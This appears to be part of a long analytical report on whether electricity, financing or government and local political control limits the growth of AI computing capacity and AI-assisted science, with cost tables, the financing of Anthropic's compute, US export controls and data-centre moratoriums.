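| Epoch AI and EPRI | Power capacity for AI worldwide | About 30 GW at year-end (Epoch AI) | 100 GW |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS | US data centre capacity under development | Not given | Over 80 GW |

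The IEA counts energy used over a year, and the others count the power that sites can draw at one moment. A thousand terawatt-hours spread evenly over a year is 114 gigawatts, but that total includes every data centre, even those that store photographs and process bank payments. The projection that Works in Progress cites, by Epoch and EPRI (the American electricity industry's research institute), covers AI alone and assumes that growth continues at its 2025 rate. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the figure of 30 gigawatts for late 2025, about the peak demand of New York State.

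The CSIS and IEA figures differ even when both are in terawatt-hours. CSIS writes that the American projects could use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to add only about 500. CSIS's figure also looks high for 80 gigawatts, which would use about 700 terawatt-hours running at full capacity all year. CSIS took its number from a list of projects at various stages of development. The IEA assumes that many projects will be late or never open, and it says that bottlenecks have made faster growth less likely. The IEA forecast therefore doesn't measure how much electricity AI companies would use if they could get it.

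Epoch AI finds that AI hardware does about 40% more computation per unit of energy each year. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, so its power needs should have grown about 1.9-fold. At that rate, they would rise from 30 gigawatts in late 2025 to 100 by the end of 2027, three years earlier than Epoch and EPRI project. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 25% a year, down from 50% in 2025. Either these forecasts are too low or something, possibly a shortage of electricity, memory or money, will slow the installation of chips considerably.

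IEA analysts estimate that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, much faster than hardware efficiency has improved. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing a simple text answer, so total energy use has kept rising.

### The argument that companies can buy their way out

In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025), Ho, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. They reason that electricity is a small share of a data centre's cost, so a company that spends tens of billions of dollars on chips can afford to pay far more than the usual price for power. This makes expensive alternatives to the grid worthwhile: on-site gas generators, solar panels with batteries, and agreements to use less power when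 the grid is under strain.

A rough calculation shows how strong the starting point is. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should cost well over $40 billion and draw 1.2 gigawatts. Suppose a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion and its owner writes that off over five years, at $8 billion a year. Running constantly at full power, the campus would use 8.76 terawatt-hours a year.

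| Price of electricity per megawatt-hour | Annual electricity bill | Share of annual cost | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0.7 billion | 8% | – |
| $160 (average US household rate) | $1.4 billion | 15% | 8% |
| $240 | $2.1 billion | 21% | 16% |

Doubling the price of power costs an extra $0.7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Leaving the finished campus idle for a year wastes $8 billion. The owner should therefore pay double for power that arrives a year sooner. This calculation slightly overstates the case, because a developer who expects the delay can buy the chips later, and would then lose a year's revenue instead of a year of the chips' life. That may be just as bad for a frontier lab competing with rivals.

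A data centre that runs on its own gas generators has to pay for spares as well as fuel, because it can't draw on the hundreds of other generators on a grid when one breaks. AI servers are also hard to supply, since their demand can swing by more than half their rated capacity within a second. IEA analysts find that a site needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, so a one-gigawatt campus needs 1.3–1.7 gigawatts. At an assumed $2,500 per kilowatt, that would cost $3.3–4.3 billion, about a tenth of the price of the campus. This is affordable, but turbines are scarce, so the IEA doubts that on-site generation is clearly a faster way to get power at scale.

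Solar power does not depend on turbine makers. In a sunny region, panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so one gigawatt of steady demand takes roughly five gigawatts of panels, with perhaps 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the nights. If panels cost $1 a watt to install and batteries $200 a kilowatt-hour, the total is $8.6 billion. That adds about a fifth to the cost of the campus, though the panels will outlast several generations of chips. The panels also need on the order of 100 square kilometres of land, and the campus needs backup power in cloudy weeks. The record 30 gigawatts of solar that American developers installed in 2024 would supply only about six one-gigawatt campuses.

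Flexible demand looks like by far the cheapest option. Grids are full for only a few hours a year. In Texas, 42% of generating capacity went unused for half of 2024. If a data centre agreed to shut down for the 100 hours a year when the grid is most strained, it would lose about 1% of its output, worth roughly $90 million at the costs above. In return, the grid operator might connect it before finishing the upgrades. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, already offers power plants a similar deal, called "connect and manage", and its queue moves faster than any other American grid operator's. SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects on-site generation to win out over flexible demand.

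A lab could also split a large training run across several sites, so that no single connection had to supply all the power. Epoch AI has sketched a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. It expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first, which suggests that they do not yet find power scarce enough to make splitting a run worth the trouble.

### What companies built in 2026

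Construction in 2026 supports Epoch's argument more than CSIS's, but not completely. Epoch AI reports that the record power capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the IEA found, using satellite tracking, that the capacity of specialised AI sites more than tripled in 18 months. If power were a hard limit, the largest sites should have stopped growing first.

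Companies are also buying on-site power. SemiAnalysis had reported earlier that every major AI cluster except Elon Musk's ran on the grid. In 2026, it counted 75 gigawatts of binding orders for on-site generating equipment for AI, about 20 of them from the second quarter. But it expected only about three gigawatts of American data centre capacity to be running this way by the end of the year, and warned that the other projects could go wrong in many ways. The IEA found that only a fifth of on-site gas projects in the United States had started clearing land or building, and it expects 15–27 gigawatts by 2030. Even allowing for spare generators, 75 gigawatts of equipment should serve at least 44 gigawatts of demand, so the two organisations disagree about how much of it will arrive, or when, although some of the orders are newer than the IEA's report.

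By April 2026, Stargate had 0.3 gigawatts running in Abilene and six more sites under construction, with more than nine gigawatts planned by 2029. Delays are common. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* reports that 26% of the capacity expected in one recent year was delayed, and that Microsoft has an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders it cannot fill because it lacks power. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and would profit from more of it, but the backlog figure comes from Microsoft's own disclosure and is the best piece of evidence for CSIS's position. Other projects are in trouble for reasons that have little to do with engineering, such as local opposition.

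The price of old chips can help show whether power or chips are in short supply. If power is scarce and chips are plentiful, data centre owners should unplug older chips and give their electricity to newer ones, which do more work per watt. Rents for old chips should then fall, but H100 rents rose sharply in early 2026, which suggests a shortage of chips. This test isn't decisive, because owners can't easily replace old chips with new ones. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and many older buildings could not supply or cool the new racks.

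CSIS's account of idle chips describes conditions in 2025, and it may well have been right then. That would fit Dylan Patel's view that the input in shortest supply keeps changing.

### China has the power but not the chips

China comes closest to being a country where electricity does not limit AI. After touring the country's AI centres, Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, wrote, "Everywhere we went, people treated energy availability as a given" (Fortune, 2025). If electricity were the main limit on AI, China ought to have the largest data centres.

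Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Huawei site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Together, the two capacity estimates imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

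Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 at the end of 2025, so Huawei's chips need roughly twice as much power for the same work. Cheap and plentiful electricity makes that tolerable. Matching Colossus 2 with the same chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts. That is a lot, but not impossible for China, which Stonepeak says adds power capacity at roughly eight times the American rate. Getting enough chips would be much harder. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. CSIS describes chips sitting idle for lack of power. The district around Horinger may have a milder version of the reverse problem, since its racks are only about 76% full. But new data centres fill up gradually everywhere, so this is only weak evidence that chips are the scarcer input there.

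The comparison shows that abundant power cannot make up for a lack of chips. It reveals little about China's total computing capacity, which is spread over many sites, and it does not rule out that power shortages are slowing the United States. American companies have the chips and might well build faster with China's grid. Their progress without it is still impressive, since the larger of the two sites is in the United States, which has the worse power problem.

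### Too little energy, or too few connections

People who say that AI is running out of power can mean that the world produces too little electricity, that a region has too few power plants to meet peak demand, or that a data centre cannot get connected to the grid. More fuel would solve only the first of these problems.

There is little evidence of a general shortage of energy. The IEA forecasts that data centres will use around 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, and CSIS itself regards the US natural gas supply as ample. The evidence for local shortages is much stronger. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of about 50 gigawatts, close to Britain's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would together need more power than the whole area's current peak demand,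 according to *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

There is also a shortage of plants for peak hours. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to meet its projected demand, and its suppliers paid $14.7 billion at auction, up from $2.2 billion the year before. But this shortage, too, is partly due to delays in connecting plants to the grid. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's queue for five years or more, and Works in Progress calculates that connecting 30% of them would have cut the cost of the auction by 63%.

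The evidence therefore suggests that grid connections, and the turbines and transformers they depend on, are a much tighter limit than energy itself. Governments could free capacity within a few years, without any new power plants, by auctioning places in the connection queue or by giving faster connections to data centres that agree to switch off at peak times. Faster approval alone would not be enough for long, though, because even if regulators cleared every queue, the projects would still have to rely on the same few turbine factories.

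The amounts of electricity science needs are small. Aurora, an American government supercomputer with 63,744 GPUs, draws about 39 megawatts, less than a quarter of Horinger's load. Answering the messages of the ten million scientists imagined earlier would take something like 60 megawatts, even with a frontier model, but running their agents around the clock would take about eight gigawatts.

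## The case that money is the limit

Chips, turbines and grid connections now cost so much that even the richest companies are struggling to pay for them out of income. A lack of money could slow AI-driven science in two ways. AI capability would grow more slowly if investors stopped paying for data centres, and researchers would get fewer results from the AI they already have if governments stopped paying for laboratories. In late 2026, spending on data centres was growing by more than 70% a year, while government spending on laboratories was hardly growing.

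### When spending outruns income

Hyperscalers, the companies that build most data centres, long paid for them from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests any. Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle grew by about 70% a year from early 2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by about 23% a year. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026 and be 38% larger a year later.

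The third-quarter results fit the forecast well. Amazon's free cash flow was −$33.5 billion, Alphabet's −$9.1 billion and Meta's −$2.1 billion (第一财经, 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Microsoft's was +$18.6 billion, so the four companies' combined free cash flow was −$26 billion. Alphabet and Meta went negative earlier than Epoch's trend lines implied, although Alphabet's figure includes a $5.2 billion European fine. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier.

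These companies can be profitable and still have negative free cash flow, because they pay for a data centre at once but deduct its cost from reported profits over the years they use it. Profits can also include gains that bring in no cash. Amazon (2026) reported $62.6 billion of net income for the second quarter, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly from its stake in Anthropic. It could not spend those gains on chips without selling shares.

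To keep raising their spending, the hyperscalers therefore have to use savings, borrow, lease or sell shares. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Its share price fell more than 11% after the October results, partly because its search business was growing more slowly. S&P Global Ratings doesn't expect the cash flow of the six largest builders to recover until 2029.

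So far, the builders have not slowed down. Fitzgerald puts the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, and their plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity that it had the money to buy.

### What fourfold growth would cost

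The greater difficulty comes once the leading labs can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that the labs can then keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the industry's annual capital spending more than doubles every year.

For the world's stock of compute to quadruple each year, the amount added each year must quadruple too. Better chips would provide part of the increase. Epoch estimates that computation per dollar improves by about 30% a year over the long run, so spending would have to grow 3.1-fold each year. In 2025, though, the world's compute tripled while hyperscalers' spending rose by only 70%. If compute per dollar kept improving at that rate, spending would need to grow 2.3-fold each year. The table starts from Epoch's round figure of $1 trillion in 2027 and compares the required spending with analysts' forecasts in Vanguard's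 *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

| Year | Spending needed for fourfold growth | Analysts' forecast for hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3–3.1 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $5.1–9.5 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's annual output, so by 2029 data centres would need around 5–9% of that output. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically.

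The analysts could easily be wrong, since their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). But they would have to be wrong by a factor of two for 2028 and at least four for 2029. This is the strongest argument that money will limit AI capability. It implies that growth would slow rather than stop, because a trillion dollars a year would still buy many chips, and better ones each year.

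### Longer waits for bigger projects

Investment may also grow slowly because investors want to see results before they commit more. Increasing compute a thousandfold at once would be ruinous if demand failed to appear, so Epoch AI expects investors to increase it about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each increase. Investors have to wait longer to see the returns from larger increases.

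| A lab's investment in compute | What the lab needs | Time before it can use the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
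| About $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute spending adds about a year of delay. OpenAI's compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 2.9 years. An extra year would stretch that to 3.9 years and cut growth to 1.8-fold a year. Epoch estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would then arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

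The size of the delay is uncertain. Elsewhere in the analysis, Epoch mentions a delay of eight months per tenfold increase and calls four months plausible. The estimates date from 2025, and spending has since sped up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

The weakest assumption is that investors wait until they know what demand will be. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, before it can know this (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Labs have ordered early despite long construction times, which make each order riskier, and one bad year could make lenders much more cautious.

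### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how other companies borrowed nearly the whole amount, relying on Anthropic's promise to pay rent. They arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so the case is a fairly hard test of lenders' willingness to fund such projects.

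About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for chips. Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, for five years. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows from investors led by Apollo-managed funds. It buys the racks of chips as they arrive, in about 16 batches, and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

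The lenders are in three groups, or tranches, which differ in who gets paid first.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

Broadcom helps make the TPUs, so it gains from every rack. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It must then make up whatever the A1 and A2 lenders are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding and the racks sold for $15 billion, the A lenders would get that $15 billion and another $15 billion from Broadcom, while the B lenders would get nothing.

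The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders because they lack Broadcom's guarantee and are repaid last, so the guarantee is worth at most that difference. On $24 billion, the difference is $660 million a year, which is small compared with Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could probably have afforded 8.5% on the full $24 billion, but investors may not have lent that much at that rate. The deal shows only that they would lend $4.5 billion on those terms.

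The other $15.2 billion pays for buildings. At each of five sites, a project company borrows the money, builds a data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which subleases it to Anthropic. Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. In return for this guarantee, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. Lenders still charge 7.75% interest there, perhaps because the guarantee has limits and starts only when the lease does, so it does not protect them against construction delays.

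Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The evidence is good for sums of this size, but the method may not work for much larger ones. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone want to support more than 20 gigawatts of similar projects by the end of 2028. On the terms of the first deal, 20 gigawatts would take up to $690 billion of debt, with Broadcom liable for as much as $580 billion. Its exposure would be lower in practice, since labs would repay the early loans while later ones were still growing. Even so, lenders might start to doubt Broadcom's guarantee well before it reached $580 billion.

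### The flotation and the bond market

Anthropic sought money from investors again in November 2026, when it sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised $91.6 billion, and seven suppliers, including Google, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately (Anthropic). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees. Google and AMD had already promised $12.5 billion of this money under earlier agreements.

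Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. It expects its commitments to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after the first twelve months. All the money raised by the flotation would cover one year at that average.

The rest has to come from customers or lenders. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the second quarter Anthropic had just over two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute. To keep that ratio with a compute bill of $117 billion a year, it would need about $240 billion in annual revenue, five times its second-quarter rate. That is conceivable, since its revenue grew about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, but few companies have ever had that much revenue.

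Suppliers would also lend Anthropic money directly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt every quarter, so a billion dollars of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom is Anthropic's supplier, guarantor, potential lender and shareholder. Such arrangements make it harder to tell how much outsiders would lend on Anthropic's credit alone. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would also lose sales just as its guarantees came due.

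Borrowing was getting more expensive for other borrowers. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in September, buyers of highly rated bonds were cautious about AI companies but bid eagerly for bonds from banks and industrial firms. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and had $35.6 billion of debt, rose from 9.675% in June to about 15% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave still pays the old rate on bonds it has already sold, but the new yield indicates what further borrowing would cost.

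Interest rates matter much more to a data centre than electricity prices do. If a company borrowed the full $40 billion for a one-gigawatt campus, the first year's interest would be $2.3 billion at 5.75% and $6 billion at 15%. The higher rate would add $3.7 billion to that year's costs, compared with $0.7 billion for doubling the price of power.

In late 2026, money was probably a limit for weaker builders, but not for the strongest. Buyers had reserved much of the memory supply through 2027. If the strongest builders had been short of money, memory makers would have had unsold stock and chip rents would have fallen. If lenders withdrew, money could limit the strongest builders too within months, which is much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

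### Public money for research

Private investors pay for data centres because they expect to earn the money back from customers. Much of science has no customers, so governments pay for it. In the United States, most federal money for university research comes from three agencies. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) covers most other fields, and the Department of Energy's Office of Science runs national laboratories and supercomputers.

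In 2025, the White House asked Congress for deep cuts to all three for the 2026 financial year. Congress rejected most of the cuts in early 2026.

| Agency | 2025 budget | White House request for 2026 | What Congress approved for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | About $48 billion | About $28 billion | $48.7 billion |
| NSF | $9.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | $8.2 billion | $7.1 billion | $8.4 billion |
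| Total | About $65 billion | About $39 billion | About $66 billion |

The American total rose by about 1%, less than inflation. That figure doesn't reflect the full disruption to laboratories, because the NIH and NSF cancelled thousands of existing grants in 2025, some of which courts later restored. A laboratory that loses a grant halfway through an experiment may have to abandon the experiment, even if Congress keeps the agency's budget level. China's central government planned to spend about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) on science and technology in 2025, 10% more than the year before. The Chinese and American totals cover different kinds of spending, so it is better to compare their growth rates than their levels.

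All of these sums are small compared with spending on data centres. At their third-quarter pace, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spend as much in 29 days as the three American agencies do in a year, though not all of the companies' spending goes on AI. Anthropic's compute bill for the next twelve months is larger than the three agencies' budgets combined. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US output in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while the agencies' budgets come to about 0.2%.

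Universities argue that AI makes this public money more necessary. Hourihan (2025) writes in *The American Science Acceleration Project*, a letter to two US senators on behalf of the Association of American Universities, that AI-enabled science at scale needs experts in many fields, well-organised data, trained staff and public computing. Companies have little reason to pay for research that anyone can use, and Hourihan adds that charities cannot come close to matching the scale of government funding. The association's members receive much of this money and so have an interest in more funding, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on that interest.

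### What another dollar buys

Increasing the four companies' capital spending by a tenth would cost about $73 billion, compared with $6.6 billion for the same percentage increase at the three science agencies. The lower cost alone does not make the agencies' increase the better purchase, because extra spending on data centres helps every industry that uses AI, while extra money for the agencies goes only to research.

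While memory is scarce, part of any extra spending on data centres goes to memory makers' profits, and the rest helps pay for new factories, which take years to open. An individual scientist can buy compute more easily. At the March 2026 price, a million dollars would rent 49 H100s for a year. That may be the best use of the money for a group that trains its own models, but it would do little for the hospital group, which has 200 candidate drugs and room to test ten a year.

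AI can nevertheless help laboratories discover more with the same money. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 200 candidates would work, and each test costs $100,000. If the group picks at random, a million dollars pays for ten tests, which find one working drug on average. If using a model to pick candidates doubles the success rate, the same number of tests finds two on average.

The effect reverses if the predictions are good enough. With a perfect ranking, the first 20 tests would find all 20 working drugs, and money for a twenty-first test would be wasted unless the model also supplied new candidates. If researchers could trust a model without any tests, they would not need most of their laboratory budget. Few fields are close to that point, and where predictions are still unreliable, AI probably raises the value of an extra experiment.

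For desk work, by contrast, AI could make money less of a limit. If AI can write analysis code cheaply, a laboratory needs less grant money to pay someone to write it. If 40% of a grant pays for desk work and the rest pays for experiments, halving the cost of desk work would let the laboratory raise its spending on experiments from 60% of the grant to 80%, an increase of a third. But doctoral students do much of the desk work while they learn to become scientists, so cutting it could leave fewer people able to run experiments later.

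Fewer scientists in OpenAI's survey felt held back by funding than by a lack of time or staff. But these complaints overlap, because a laboratory with more money can often hire staff. Extra money also takes time to have an effect. A modest, steady increase lets laboratories hire and equip people as they become available, while a sudden doubling would leave laboratories competing for the same trained specialists.

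## The case that political control and unequal access are the limit

However much money it has, a company in Beijing cannot import Nvidia's best chips without an American licence, and a developer in Trenton, Ohio, cannot plan a large data centre if the town's voters have banned them. Some researchers therefore think that the world has enough compute and that access to it is the real limit. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov argue in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) that the problem is not capacity as such but "where that capacity is located and who can use it". They cite an estimate that in April 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing power and China about 15%.

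Governments control access to AI through chip sales, model releases and data centre construction. Frontier labs also control access by deciding which scientists get their strongest models and on what terms. These controls strongly affect where AI capability grows, but there is much less evidence that they hold back scientific results, except for researchers who need supercomputers.

### Export controls on chips

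The US Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Exporters need a licence, which the department can refuse, and the rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology. But the restrictions depended mainly on where a chip went, and much less on who used it. A Chinese company could therefore rent Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and train a model on them over the internet.

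On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule to close this gap. According to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026), its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Under the rule, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), exporters and data centres must find out whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo owns or controls their customers, even indirectly. More than 20 countries, including China, are under such an embargo. Sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need new licences, because the department sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule will have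 little visible effect before February 2027.

The gap may have been large. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have gone to China. If a one-gigawatt campus costs $40 billion, including buildings, $12 billion would pay for about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times as many as Huawei has at Horinger.

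Export controls have probably held back Chinese AI capability. Huawei has a far smaller supply of high-bandwidth memory than Nvidia, partly because of the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. But relaxing a control doesn't deliver chips at once. The United States has approved some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. But Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler has pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. American approval may not be enough, because China's government can also block purchases. In 2025 its regulators discouraged companies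 from buying some of Nvidia's chips.

While memory is scarce, export controls mostly change who gets the chips. Chip designers can sell everything they make, so a chip that a Chinese lab cannot buy goes to a lab elsewhere. The world's total computing capacity stays about the same, but more of it is in the United States. Chip production is therefore still the tighter limit on the growth of AI capability worldwide, though the export licence may be the tighter limit for a Chinese lab.

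An effect on Chinese science is harder to find. Bianchini and colleagues counted papers up to 2024 that combined AI with supercomputing, and found that China and the United States led the growth. This is weak evidence that the controls did no harm, since they had been in force only two years and many of the papers would have relied on chips bought earlier.

### Control over models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Olson (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using the models in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States, so a company that can't check every user's nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone.

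An executive order in June also called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The framework is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but a lab that has just seen a rival lose two models has a good reason to volunteer. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

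Outsiders cannot tell how much delay the framework causes. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). As a rough upper limit, if labs held back every model for the full 30 days, the public would always be using models a month older than necessary. If a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, a month's delay is equivalent to having about 11% less compute. The delay would not accumulate from one model to the next, and labs could use the new model for their own research while they waited, so capability growth would hardly slow.

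The withdrawal in June lasted 19 days. Scientists in OpenAI's survey estimated that their work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. At that ratio, a scientist who lost all AI for 19 days would lose about nine days' work. But scientists lost only two models and could switch to others, so the real loss was probably much smaller. The share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI rose sixfold between April and August, a period that includes the withdrawal.

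The event may have a larger effect on what people outside the United States are willing to rely on. Olson says Britain wants home-grown AI that businesses could fall back on if they lost access to American models. A European university planning a five-year project has the same problem. It can keep an open model on its own computers, but that model may be weaker, and the university needs chips to run it.

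### Control over sites

In July 2026 New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The pause applies to sites of at least 50 megawatts (Coen, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). It halts $10 billion of development, according to the headline of Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

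Other states have been slow to follow, but many towns and counties have acted on their own. By August, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction, usually while officials wrote development standards (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports eight new moratoriums and Kentucky's first permanent county ban in a single week in September. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that on 3 November voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

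One of those votes was in Trenton, where about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The property developer Prologis already had the city's permission for a 250-megawatt data centre and had spent more than $42 million on it. It sued the city on 12 November, arguing that a new law cannot cancel permits a developer has already relied on. Planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, accepted similar reasoning without a lawsuit. They approved a data centre under the old zoning rules because the developers had applied before the city changed them.

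Developers elsewhere claim that officials exceeded their authority or denied them due process or equal protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. The results so far are mixed. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid, which put a $5 billion project back on the county's agenda (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge but left the company free to sue again, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*.

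The bans have stopped only a small part of American construction. At $40 billion a gigawatt, the $10 billion of projects in New York would amount to about a quarter of a gigawatt, or 0.3% of the 80 gigawatts under development nationally. If each of the 40 votes in November had stopped a project as large as Trenton's, they would have blocked ten gigawatts, an eighth of that total. That estimate is far too high, since some of the measures only expressed opposition, but it shows that local politics could become a serious limit if the bans keep spreading.

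Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled what such decisions cost in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They estimated the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States at roughly $10 billion over twelve years, and then changed one condition at a time.

| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
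| Doubled electricity price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million |

A year's delay reduces the data centre's value more than any of the other changes, but only by about 5.5%. Developers therefore have a strong reason to move to a friendlier town and little reason to abandon the project. The exception is a site with a scarce grid connection, which the developer can't take to a new site. Urbano reports that Prince William County, in Northern Virginia, is moving to end "by-right" development, which lets developers build in certain zones without a special vote. Restrictions there could do more damage than a ban in a county where nobody planned to build.

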